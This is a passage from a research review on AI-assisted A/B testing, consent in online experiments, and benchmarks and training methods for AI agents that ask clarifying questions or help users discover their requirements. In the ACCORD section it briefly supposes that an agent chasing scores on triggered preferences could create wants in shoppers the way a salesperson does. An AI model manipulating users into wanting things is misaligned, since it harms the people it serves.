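*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) covers experiments in seven parts of an online retailer's business. Five one-week experiments in December 2023, with almost 4.8 million consumers, showed some people product descriptions written by humans and others the same descriptions with AI-written ones added. Most of the retailer's tests were short, and the AI mostly worked in the background. The tests could measure sales very precisely, but customers who didn't know they were using AI were unlikely to start wanting anything new from it.

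Companies also use AI to run the tests. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues at Meta built an agent that retrieves, checks and diagnoses results (*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, 2026). People still decide what to launch, and ordinary statistical software does the calculations because a language model may give different answers to the same question.

Language models that predict how people would respond could replace the users in these experiments. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that, unlike a test on real people, which is correct by design, a test on simulated users is correct only if certain assumptions hold. Researchers can check some of these assumptions against past experiments, but not for a truly new kind of change. Simulated users are therefore least trustworthy for requirements that nobody has encountered before.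 They might still be a cheap way to discard bad button text before real users see it.

### Experiments without specific consent

Bing once deliberately slowed down its search results for some users. It found that each tenth of a second of delay changed revenue by 0.6%, then worth $18 million a year, which helped it decide how many engineers should work on speed. Website users usually accept general terms that allow changes to the service, but companies rarely ask them about a particular experiment. Critics object that this makes people research subjects without their knowledge. Medical researchers, by contrast, would normally have to ask volunteers before giving them a slightly worse treatment.

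The usual defence of testing without users' consent is that companies change their products all the time without asking anyone, and that a test exposes fewer people to a bad change. When Microsoft planned to put more advertisements on the MSN home page, a 12-day test on 5% of American users showed that the lost clicks would cost more than the advertisements earned, so the other 95% never saw them. Asking for consent could also spoil the results, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and people who know what a test is about may behave differently.

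This is a strong defence of testing a change that the company would otherwise have released to everyone. It doesn't apply to the delays, because Bing never intended to release a slower search engine, so the test didn't protect anyone from one. Bing did later hold back features that slowed the page, so users in general probably benefited. But that makes the experiment more like medical research, in which some people are made worse off for the good of others, and medical researchers ask for consent for that reason.

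A delay of a tenth of a second does users little harm. Some harms last longer. Three months after one fault at Bing, the affected users had still not fully returned to their earlier level of use. A month with a worse tutor could matter more to a child than either. Asking users for consent is sometimes practical, as in the Facebook study, whose participants chose to install a browser extension. But that study had 1,810 participants, and the developers of the email assistant would need consent from about 244,000 people to find out whether the button raises subscriptions from 5.00% to 5.25%.

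## Benchmarks of AI agents that ask about missing requirements

A live experiment on the email assistant would need many thousands of users, and it could only compare versions that somebody had already built. An AI agent working for one person can find out what that person wants more easily, by asking before it acts. Since 2025, researchers have built a series of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) to test whether agents ask and whether asking helps. The benchmarks focus on underspecification, where a request leaves out information the agent needs to do what the user wants.

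### Ask, assume or carry on unaware

Suppose an employee tells an agent to book a flight to Leeds on Tuesday but doesn't mention a time. The agent can ask whether to book a morning or evening flight. It can book a morning flight and tell the employee that it assumed a morning meeting. Or it can book the morning flight without noticing that the employee left the time open.

The best choice depends on how much a wrong booking and a question would each burden the employee. Suppose morning is the most likely reading but has a 0.3 probability of being wrong. On a scale that combines money and annoyance, a wrong booking counts as 10 and answering a question counts as 1.

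acting: 0.3 × 10 = 3

asking: 1

The agent should ask. But the employee may not know yet when the meeting is. The agent then has to guess anyway, and the question has only added to the cost:

asking a user who can't answer: 1 + 3 = 4

If the employee can answer with probability a, asking costs 1 + 3 × (1 − a) on average, which is less than 3 only if a is more than a third. The agent therefore has to judge both how likely the employee is to know the answer and how likely its own guess is to be wrong.

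Stating an assumption works well when mistakes are easy to undo. If the airline allows free cancellation for a day and the employee reads the message in time, the loss from a wrong booking might be 2 instead of 10. The average loss from acting is then only 0.6, less than the loss from asking. With a non-refundable ticket, the employee only learns from the message what went wrong.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the value of a question, which is the best result the agent can expect after hearing the answer minus the best result it can expect now. Asking "Morning or evening?" is worth 3 if the user knows the answer, because the answer removes an expected loss of 3. Asking "Window or aisle?" is worth nothing if the airline assigns seats at random, since no answer would change the booking.

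### The conversation as a decision process

Most real requests leave out more than one thing, and the answer to one question affects what is worth asking next. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a decision process, an agent makes a series of choices, each of which changes the situation it faces next. "Markov" means the current situation contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. "Partially observable" means the agent can see only part of that situation.

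The agent sees only the conversation, not the task the user has in mind or how much of it the user has put into words so far. At each turn, the agent can send another message or commit to a task, which ends the conversation. A language model is given the real task and plays the user, gradually becoming more specific. In one example, the user wants a toy excavator for a small child but starts with "I need something to keep him busy".

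After each turn, the researchers ask the agent in a separate conversation to rank 15 candidate tasks, one of which is right. They then calculate a reward:

reward = 1.5 × rank score − 0.02 × number of turns

The rank score runs from 1, if the right task is at the top, to 0, if it is at the bottom. An agent that commits after one turn with the right task in eighth place gets 0.75 − 0.02 = 0.73. If five more turns would bring the right task up to third place, the agent would get 1.29 − 0.12 = 1.17 by waiting. Moving the right task up one place raises the reward by about as much as five extra turns lower it, so the reward gives little weight to the user's time, which a busy manager might value more.

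In July 2026, Dai and colleagues reported scores for 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. When users started with the vaguest requests, the models put the right task first 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in command-line computing. The best scores in those three areas were 54%, 40% and 61%. Random guessing would give 7%. GPT-5.4 usually committed to an answer within about two turns.

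All 14 models did well when the researchers told them exactly what to do, so lack of skill at the task itself doesn't explain the shopping scores. Poor questions seem to be a large part of the problem. In a smaller test with clearer requests, 50 people took the agent's place and found the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model. The models' median score rose from about 25% to 49.5% when they read these people's conversations. However, that test had only five products. Most models almost always identified the dog treats, and only one model ever identified the travel mug.

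### Coding and travel tests from 2025

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to shorten 500 reports of problems in real software projects until they lacked the details needed for a solution. Agents tried to fix the software using the full report, the short one, or the short one with the chance to question a simulated user who had the full report.

In the third case, the instructions said that details were missing and required the agents to ask about them. Every model then fixed more problems than it had with the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while the older Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

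Without such instructions the agents hardly ever asked. Vijayvargiya and colleagues then mixed full and short reports and told the agents only to ask if something was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the short reports and asked needlessly about 8% of the full ones. Stronger encouragement reduced these figures to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strong the encouragement. When moderately encouraged, Llama 3.1 70B asked about 95% of the full reports and 91% of the short ones, so its questions had little to do with whether anything was missing.

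*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on travel planning. A simulated traveller had several preferences and hinted at them when asked. For example, a traveller who wanted direct flights might mention a tightly packed schedule. For each part of the trip, an agent scored 1 for the best option, 0.8 for another option that met every preference and 0 for anything else. In July 2025, GPT-4o had the highest average, 0.33, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 0.32 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered only 26% of the preferences through its own questions, which was the highest share of any model tested.

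When the agents could suggest several options for each part of the trip and only the best one counted, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, although the share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27% to 15%. Qian and colleagues regard this as guesswork. It could still be useful to a real traveller who can't describe the right hotel but would recognise it in a list of six, since that traveller would also care mainly about the best suggestion.

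### Deep research agents

A deep research agent searches the web and writes a long report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong et al., 2026) starts with questions that three junior researchers asked such an agent over two weeks. The researchers reworded each question until they were satisfied with the report. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version included something missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit such as a time period or place, 37% lacked a technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer.

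Researchers may not have had all of these omitted requirements in mind from the start. One who added "in children" probably did, but one who added a technical term may have learned it from the agent's first report.

Wen and colleagues removed the same kinds of information from the questions in three existing benchmarks. They then sorted the agents' responses according to whether the agent asked the user a question, stated an assumption or noticed nothing. The October 2026 results for the most heavily stripped questions in one benchmark, ResearchQA, were:

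| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Noticed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The quality of the agents' answers, judged against the original questions, fell by 60% to 65% when they were given these stripped questions. But their citations supported their claims about as often as before in the two benchmarks where the researchers could check. For example, one question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the words about tonsil surgery, DR Tulu's report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader could easily trust such a report, because its citations would not show that the agent had answered a different question.

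In three of the four types of stripped question, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't noticed anything missing. Stating the assumption may not have caused the larger loss. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, and large gaps are harder to fill by guessing. Telling agents to state their assumptions on a random half of the questions would be a fairer test of whether doing so lowers quality. The study also had no simulated user to answer the agents' questions, so it couldn't measure how much asking would have helped.

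### Models of late 2026

Newer models do better when told to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelancing website, that each paid at least $4,000. The agent can question a simulated client without limit, then must build the software without further help. It passes a task only if the software passes every acceptance test. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. GLM-5.3 Flash had the lowest score of the nine models, at 39%.

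Two of the models also did the tasks without asking anything, and again with the complete requirements from the start:

| Model (October 2026) | No questions | Questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions therefore closed more than half of the gap. Some of the remaining failures occurred because agents misunderstood the answers. Depending on the model, agents misstated 3% to 6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

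The instructions required the agents to clarify important details, so these scores don't show whether the models would ask unprompted. *ClarifyCodeBench* (July 2026) found that even advanced models asked few useful questions about ambiguous programming problems. Models that reason at length before replying could write better code from complete requirements, but their questions were not much better.

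### Training models to ask

Training that rewards each reply on its own tends to favour immediate answers, since a question achieves nothing until the user replies. CollabLLM, a training method that Wu, Galley and colleagues published in 2025, instead simulates how the conversation might continue after a reply and rewards the reply based on the outcome. An assistant booking a flight could then get a higher reward for asking "Morning or evening?" than for booking immediately, because asking leads to fewer wrong flights. Pranav M R and colleagues describe the reward as a combination of task success, conversational efficiency and user engagement.

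Pranav M R and colleagues used a simpler reward. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a language model turn the rest into an ordinary request for an image. The assistant, a small open model (Qwen3-8B), could ask a simulated user one question for each hidden detail. It then wrote its own description of the image, and its reward was the share of hidden details that the description contained.

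The training system ran 32 conversations for each request and reinforced the assistant's behaviour in those that scored above the average. Any detail the assistant could guess from the request alone would appear in most of the 32 descriptions and give none of them much advantage, so the training mainly rewarded good questions.

In October 2026, Pranav M R and colleagues reported that a trained assistant recovered 78% of the details hidden from it, compared with 28% for the same model before training. When neither version could ask questions, they recovered 14% and 15%, so the improvement came from asking. Deciding when to stop was harder for the trained assistant, which asked fewer questions and recovered less when it could choose how many to ask.

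In another test, 76 people tried to get the assistant to reproduce a picture they could see. With the trained version, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The questions increased the image's similarity to the target by 0.016 instead of 0.009, but both gains are small on a scale with a maximum of 1. People also read and wrote more, with 267 words per conversation instead of 195, because the questions were much longer. This may be partly because the training limited the number of questions but not their length.

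Dai and colleagues got smaller gains when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on their shopping task with a version of their reward. The model identified the right product 24% of the time, up from 15%, and was both confident and wrong in 19% of conversations, down from 53%. The drop in confident errors could matter more than the gain in accuracy, because an agent that can tell when it is unsure has a reason to ask. *UserRL* (2025) similarly turned UserBench's travel tasks into a training environment.

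### What questions cost

Many of the questions agents ask don't help clarify the user's requirements. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated users documents that listed an average of 193 requirements for a game, app or website. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, started from a request of about a dozen words and could question the user for up to 20 rounds. In October 2026, only 20% to 33% of each model's questions clarified anything in the document. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest share, but it then wrote the requirements document that best matched the user's. It may have filled many gaps correctly without asking, which the share of useful questions doesn't measure.

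The researchers gave the simulated users different personalities, based on real conversations between developers and coding agents. GPT-5.6 Sol typically stopped after two or three rounds with a precise expert but continued for 14 or 15 with a vague user, although only 8% of its questions to vague users clarified anything. This resembles the case in the flight example where the agent asks someone who can't answer. Showing a vague user a rough version of the website would probably be more useful than continuing to ask questions.

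Agents can avoid some questions by looking for the answers themselves first. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code before asking anything and needed about four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked straight away and needed six to learn about as much. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about technical details that the simulated user didn't know.

Real people also tire of questions, whereas most simulated users answer for as long as the test allows. Participants in the image study could answer up to 15 questions per picture and could earn a bonus for good results, but they typically stopped after three. Pranav M R and colleagues had tried to prepare for this by training another version of the assistant with simulated users who lost patience. That version did no better with impatient simulated users than the one trained with patient ones.

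In long tasks, the timing of a question also affects how much it disrupts the work. Li and colleagues had agents ask everything before they started to build, because a client may not be available throughout a long project. But some questions arise only halfway through the work. If that happens at two in the morning, waiting for an answer could waste the rest of the night, and guessing wrongly could ruin the work that follows. The agent might do better to work on parts that don't depend on the answer. None of these benchmarks counts the delay in its scores, so the scores can't show whether an agent interrupts people at sensible times.

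### Simulated users who already know the answer

In all the tests whose scores appear above, except the deep research study, the researchers fix the complete requirements in advance, hide some from the agent, and usually give those to a simulated user. They can then score the result exactly, which is nearly impossible with a real user whose wishes nobody has written down.

It also means the tests measure only how well agents recover unstated requirements. A simulated manager with a rule about the small client in its file would reveal the rule when asked. It could also explain the right tone for acknowledgements if the file described it, whereas the real manager could say only "friendly and professional". The simulated manager never uses the finished product, so it would never come to want drafted replies after two months with the assistant. An agent with a perfect score could therefore still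 disappoint someone who had not yet formed some of their requirements.

The simulated user in Dai and colleagues' test seems to develop its ideas as it talks, moving from a vague wish to a precise one, but the precise wish was there from the start. The researchers acknowledge that their simulator leaves out real uncertainty and changes of preference. When they compared it with real people, the agents found the right product about equally often, 41% of the time with people and 42% with the simulator. But those people were describing tasks they had already completed, so they knew what they wanted. Chen, Zhong and colleagues include users who change their minds, but they score the agent against a single document fixed beforehand.

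In the real Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, an average of 69% of the requirements that clients added after their first request came in the first quarter of the conversation, and 31% came later. Some of the later ones may have occurred to clients only when they saw early versions of the software. Li and colleagues gave the simulated client all the requirements that the real client had finally confirmed, right from the start. An agent in the benchmark can therefore ask an early question and learn something that the real client may not have known until well into the work.

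## Studies of requirements that form while people look at AI output

Some researchers have watched people work out what they want while looking at AI output, and others have tried to build simulated users that do the same.

### Criteria drift

Developers who run a prompt on thousands of inputs can't read every result, so they write criteria, such as "no more than 50 words", and have a short program or a second language model check each result. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each one. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of results as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

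Nine people who had built products with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. In the sample task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, describe them in a sentence each, and leave out hashtags.

The participants needed criteria to mark results, but they worked out their criteria by marking results. Shankar and colleagues call the changes that followed "criteria drift". Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad result, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two people had a rule that every item the model picked out must be a proper noun, and at first they failed any result that broke it. After seeing more results, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

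Another participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag exactly and sometimes dropped the # sign, so that #Nike became Nike. The instruction about hashtags didn't specify whether dropping the # sign was acceptable. The participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it," which closely describes a recognised requirement.

The change to the proper-noun rule is harder to interpret, because the two participants may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. If they lowered it, the new criterion reflects the model's abilities more than anyone's needs. The researchers also supplied the tweets, so no participant had a product that depended on the results. One participant twice marked a result as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks.

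Forty minutes is too short to show whether criteria eventually settle. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they do, because participants were adapting their criteria to the results they saw, and a working system keeps producing new results. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes are common. But a teacher who has marked 200 scripts presumably revises the scheme less often than one who has marked ten, so drift could become much slower without ever stopping.

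### Real drift or a reaction to the examples

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared people's criteria before and after they saw AI output. Ten experts (five dietitians and five maths teachers) and ten people who had used such services each worked on three requests, such as one for advice about breakfast cereals. They spent about 10 minutes writing criteria from the request alone, then read three AI answers and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria or adding new ones.

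Participants wrote about as many criteria in the second phase as in the first, but the topics changed. The dietitians' first criteria were about facts, such as limits on added sugar. They wrote none about whether an answer was easy to understand until they had seen some answers, and then they wrote an average of 4.2 each.

Some of the new criteria were corrections. After an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added a criterion against including them. The same dietitian had also written a criterion against ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, so she or he probably already objected to diets like these and the answer only added examples. Other new criteria were based on something a dietitian liked in an answer. One answer opened by saying that the cereal was a poor choice, and a dietitian then wrote that answers should say this right away.

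Five language models did the same exercise, and their later criteria also described features of the answers they had just read. The models had no practical need to meet, such as a diet to follow or pupils to teach, so copying from the examples is apparently enough to produce what looks like drift in criteria.

Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of the change in criteria is genuine and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people saw. Their study can't settle this, because everyone who worked on a request read the same three answers. If half of them had read three different answers, any criterion that both halves added would be more likely to reflect a real need. If another group had spent the extra 15 minutes thinking without seeing any answers, and had added just as many useful criteria, the benefit would have come from a second careful pass, as Berry and Wing suggested for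 prototypes.

People's standards may also change simply because time has passed. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) uses a set of control ideas to separate changes in the raters between two rounds from changes in the quality of the ideas.

A different approach is to give people criteria to react to. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, which scores large sets of records such as essays or patient notes. It compares the records in pairs, works out criteria from the differences, and shows people both the criteria and the rules that turn them into scores. Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation tried it. They checked the criteria once and added or deleted a few. An emergency surgeon, for example, added the patient's age because losing blood is more dangerous for a child. The experts rarely went back to the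 criteria and spent most of their remaining time changing how the criteria combined into a score.

This suggests that people can settle on a list of criteria fairly quickly if a tool has already gone through all the data, but that they take longer to decide the relative importance of the criteria. However, each session lasted only an hour, and people may accept a sensible list because it is in front of them. Several of the experts were impressed by how complete the list was, which would also make them less likely to look for what was missing.

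### DiscoverLLM's tree of undiscovered wishes

In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to train language models to help people who don't yet know what they want. In their opening example, someone asks for a personal essay and feels that the first draft is wrong but can't explain why. The next draft is too emotional, and the one after that is too distant. The person realises only after several more drafts that the essay should be restrained but still reveal something personal. Asking "What kind of tone do you want?" at the beginning would not have helped, because the person didn't yet know the answer.

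The training needs a simulated user who behaves like this. Kim and colleagues give the user a tree of requirements, which they call "intents", that runs from general to specific. For a poem, the tree might start with "includes an animal", lead to "includes a pet", and then branch into "the pet is a cat" and "the pet is indoors". The user can ask only for requirements they have discovered, and at first they have discovered only "includes an animal".

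After each reply from the assistant, the simulator updates the discovered intents with this rule:

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {i ∈ R(Iₜ) : φ(rₜ, i) = 1}

Iₜ is the set of intents the user has discovered by turn t, and rₜ is the assistant's reply. R(Iₜ) contains the intents directly below those in Iₜ, which are the only ones the user is ready to discover. φ is 1 if the reply satisfies such an intent or asks about it directly, and 0 otherwise. The new set is the old set plus the intents the reply uncovered.

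Suppose the assistant writes a poem about a wolf. A wolf isn't a pet, so the user discovers nothing and can only say that the poem isn't quite right. A poem about a dog satisfies "includes a pet", so the user discovers that they want a pet. They can now discover the cat and the indoor setting, but they can't name either yet and may only ask for "another type of pet". If the assistant then offers a choice of a cat, a parrot or a rabbit, the user discovers that they want a cat. Under this formula, starting with a poem about a cat would have uncovered only the pet, because the user can't skip a level.

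In the full simulator, options that are related but wrong also add to a running score. When the score passes a random threshold, the intent moves from undiscovered to "emerging", and later to discovered. For example, a user who has turned down a dog and a rabbit may gradually realise that they want a cat.

The assistant's reward for a reply is

reward = number of newly discovered intents − length penalty

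The length penalty applies only to long replies and never exceeds 1. If both poems were short, the dog poem would score 1 and the wolf poem 0. A very long reply that uncovered three intents would still score at least 2, so the training rewards uncovering intents more than it rewards brevity.

Kim and colleagues trained two small open models this way and tested them on five-turn conversations about stories, articles and drawings. These are the shares of intents discovered in creative writing, leaving out any that every model or no model found:

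| Version | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.2% | 38.2% |
| Told to help users discover intents | 39.0% | 37.7% |
| CollabLLM | not tested | 37.3% |
| Best DiscoverLLM version | 45.2% | 42.4% |

The gains were modest, and Llama didn't improve on articles. Even the best versions' finished stories satisfied only about a third of the most specific intents. The original Qwen model nearly always kept revising a single draft. After one early stage of training, the model offered options or asked questions too often. The version that discovered the most intents mixed the two approaches, since refining a draft can make it possible to discover more specific intents.

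Clarifying questions did poorly in Kim and colleagues' simulations. When told to help users discover their intents, Llama mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, whereas Qwen offered concrete options. CollabLLM, which had learned in training mainly to ask questions, had the same problem. But the simulator's rules partly guarantee this result. A simulated user who wants a cat isn't allowed to know it yet, so "What type of pet?" can't uncover that intent, while "Would you like a cat?" uncovers it immediately. A real person asked the first question might picture a few animals and choose one.

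Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with the original Qwen model, the same model with instructions, or a DiscoverLLM version. On a ten-point scale, 84% of those with DiscoverLLM rated the interaction 8 or higher, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the model with instructions. If the groups were equal in size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so only one more person gave DiscoverLLM a high rating than gave the original one. DiscoverLLM's users were satisfied earlier in the conversation, though. Some felt that it had anticipated their thoughts, while others found its options overwhelming or "a bit standardised". The ratings measure how much people liked the process, not how many requirements they discovered.

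### Preferences that a mention brings out

DiscoverLLM's users discover what they want from drafts. People who delegate a purchase or a booking may also discover it from a fact they hadn't known. *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark from August, tests agents on four kinds of preference. If someone asks for a flight to New York, the four might look like this:

- **Hard underspecification:** the traveller has fixed dates but forgot to mention them.
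- **Soft underspecification:** the traveller would like a direct flight but could live with a stop.
- **Unachievable preference:** the traveller's budget is lower than every available fare, so the agent has to say so and find out what else would be acceptable.
- **Triggered preference:** the traveller wants checked luggage, but realises this only when the agent mentions a fare that includes it.

The first is an unstated requirement and the last is a recognised one. ACCORD has 100 shopping tasks, with a catalogue of 1.2 million products, and 100 travel tasks, with about 14 options for each booking. The best of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, met every preference in at most 29.1% of the shopping tasks and 21.0% of the travel tasks. All five models date from 2024 or 2025 and have newer successors.

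Claude Sonnet 4.5's average scores for each kind of preference, where 1 means fully satisfied, were:

| Preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecification | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Soft underspecification | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 |

*ACCORD* calls triggered preferences the hardest for every model in both shopping and travel, but in travel three of the five models did slightly worse on unachievable preferences. The shopping scores are based on only about 35 triggered preferences in all. The number of options probably explains some of the difference between the two areas. An agent with 14 hotels can easily mention most of their features, while one with a million products may never bring up the unusual feature that the simulated shopper would like. Claude typically sent the shopper only two or three messages per task.

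The researchers also told the agents to decide before each step whether to raise an uncertainty with the user. This made little consistent difference to the stronger models. But Llama 3.1 70B used up its turns on questions, and the share of travel tasks it completed fell from 95.7% to 22.5%.

The scoring counts it as a failure if an agent never mentions something the user would have wanted. That seems fair for the luggage, because the traveller would otherwise find out at the airport and pay more. It's less clearly fair for another of the benchmark's examples, a shopper who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes. The shopper might have been happy with ordinary shoes if the agent hadn't mentioned the plates. An agent that aims for a high score on triggered preferences could end up creating wants, as a salesperson does.

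### After the user changes the request

Once a new requirement emerges, the agent still has to act on it and stop acting on whatever it replaces. To test this, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, took ordinary benchmark questions and invented earlier conversation turns that led up to them. For example, a user who finally wants to book a table in Brooklyn might first ask for restaurants in New York, then mention being vegan, then change the area, and then switch from finding a restaurant to booking one.

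Each test conversation contained two new details, two revisions and two switches of task. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly when it received everything at once, and the second is the percentage at the end of the conversation:

| Model | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
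| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

GPT 5.1's coding score collapsed, as did those of two other models, but this reflects the test's limits on tool use more than how well the models understand users. Tack and colleagues let most agents use tools up to 100 times per turn, and GPT 5.1 often reached that limit while looking through the code. DeepSeek V3.2, whose score didn't change, had a limit of 200.

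Switching tasks lowered scores the most. In maths, GPT 5.5 still scored 96% or 97% after two new details or two revisions, but only 87.5% after two switches. Losing track of what the user now wants is only part of the problem. Restating the current request in full at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score on database queries with switches from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached without any earlier conversation. The old material seems to interfere even when the agent has been told the current request.

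Users would also like the agent to remember their corrections. In *LiveAsset*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first looked at 331 messages in which real users of coding agents corrected or clarified something. In 135 of them (41%), the user pointed out a problem without saying what the result should be. Some of these users may not have known what it should be, while others probably thought it was obvious, as it is when someone reports that a button doesn't work.

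LiveAsset, their November 2026 system, works out the missing requirement by comparing the results before and after a correction. It stores the requirement with an explanation of the context, so that it can judge later whether the requirement applies. Suppose the manager in the email example complains about the cheery acknowledgement and accepts a plainer one. The assistant has to decide whether the requirement is "no exclamation marks", "no thanking people for their patience" or "no cheerfulness towards this client". A second correction could rule out one of these. Before delivering new work, LiveAsset checks it against the stored requirements and has the agent revise anything that fails.

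Liu and colleagues had simulated users correct the agents, then gave the agents the same tasks again. On research and reporting tasks, GPT-6 Luna met 22% of the requirements it should have learned when it had no record of the corrections, 80% when it could read the whole earlier conversation, and 93% with LiveAsset. Most of the gain therefore came from keeping the record. The plain record did better than LiveAsset on some other measures, including how often the agents completed shopping and travel recommendations. LiveAsset also keeps earlier requirements unless a correction contradicts them, so it could go on enforcing one that the manager gave up months ago without saying so. The study didn't test this risk.

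### Where the hidden wishes come from

In these four studies, the researchers set the final idea before the simulated users seem to develop it. DiscoverLLM's trees come from finished stories, articles and drawings. A language model lists the requirements that a finished work meets, then makes them vaguer level by level. *ACCORD*'s shopping tasks start from a product the shopper will end up wanting. Tack and colleagues start from the last question, and LiveAsset's simulated users can see the researchers' scoring criteria.

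As in the benchmarks of clarifying questions, fixing the simulated user's wish in advance makes exact scoring possible. It also means that an agent can fail to discover the wish but can never change it. A simulated user who is set to want a poem about a cat will never be satisfied with one about a dog. A real person who reads a good poem about a dog might well be satisfied with it, and would then have a different requirement from someone who read about a cat first.

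Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they "model discovery rather than construction", and that real users with no initial direction may construct their wishes entirely from what the assistant shows them. They also assume that users never abandon a wish once they have discovered it. When they checked the conversations from their study with people, they found a genuine change of mind in only 4 of 75. That supports the assumption for a writing task of about 15 minutes, but it doesn't show that the wishes existed beforehand, because people who had adopted the assistant's suggestions would have had just as little reason to change their minds.

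Like the simulated users in those benchmarks, these ones never live with the result, so they can't develop use-created requirements.

### Previews

If people need to see something before they know what they want, an agent can show them a preview before it finishes or acts. Previews can be drafts, plans or several options side by side, and they don't all reveal the same things. A plan is a short written specification, so a manager could approve "send each person a brief acknowledgement" and still dislike an exclamation mark in the message. A draft would reveal the exclamation mark, but not that the agent was about to send the message to 300 people.

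Attune shows users a plan before it changes any scores. One of the eight experts said this made the changes feel predictable "rather than completely random", and several combined many changes at once, perhaps because they could see what would happen. Another expert went back and forth with the assistant to correct a plan and wanted to edit it directly. When users can only accept a plan or ask the assistant to change it, it is harder for them to act on what they notice.

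Clickable options can help people who don't know where to begin. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) compared two groups of 14 people who were looking for something interesting to read or watch. In one group, the AI spoke first and offered options, and 13 of the 14 people used only those options in their first exchange. In the other group, people had to start the conversation, and 11 of the 14 said afterwards that they would have preferred the AI to go first. The people with options also felt more in control, even though the AI had chosen what to offer. That feeling could make it harder for people to notice that the options have narrowed their choice.

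*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that people needed more time when they had more options to judge, and that comparing options made them decide faster about the colours of images but not about summaries of texts. Comparing options doesn't necessarily improve the result. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), people followed plans for solving problems, and those who had first compared two plans were no more accurate or faster than those who hadn't. But a problem with a correct answer leaves little room for personal preference, so this finding is weak evidence about tasks such as choosing the tone of an email.

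Kim and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, that people who see a complete, polished result find it hard to imagine anything different. Designers call this fixation. It's one reason the researchers want assistants to explore in small steps instead of presenting finished work.

These preview studies measured speed, accuracy or how people felt, not whether requirements came out earlier. *Foresee* (2026) tested generated pictures of how each step of a task would turn out, with 24 people. The pictures came with extra explanations and a choice of methods, so the study can't isolate the pictures' effect. The best evidence on both effects still comes from Szymanski and colleagues, although they weren't studying previews. Three sample answers led dietitians to ask for clearer language, which they hadn't mentioned before, and for things the samples happened to do already.

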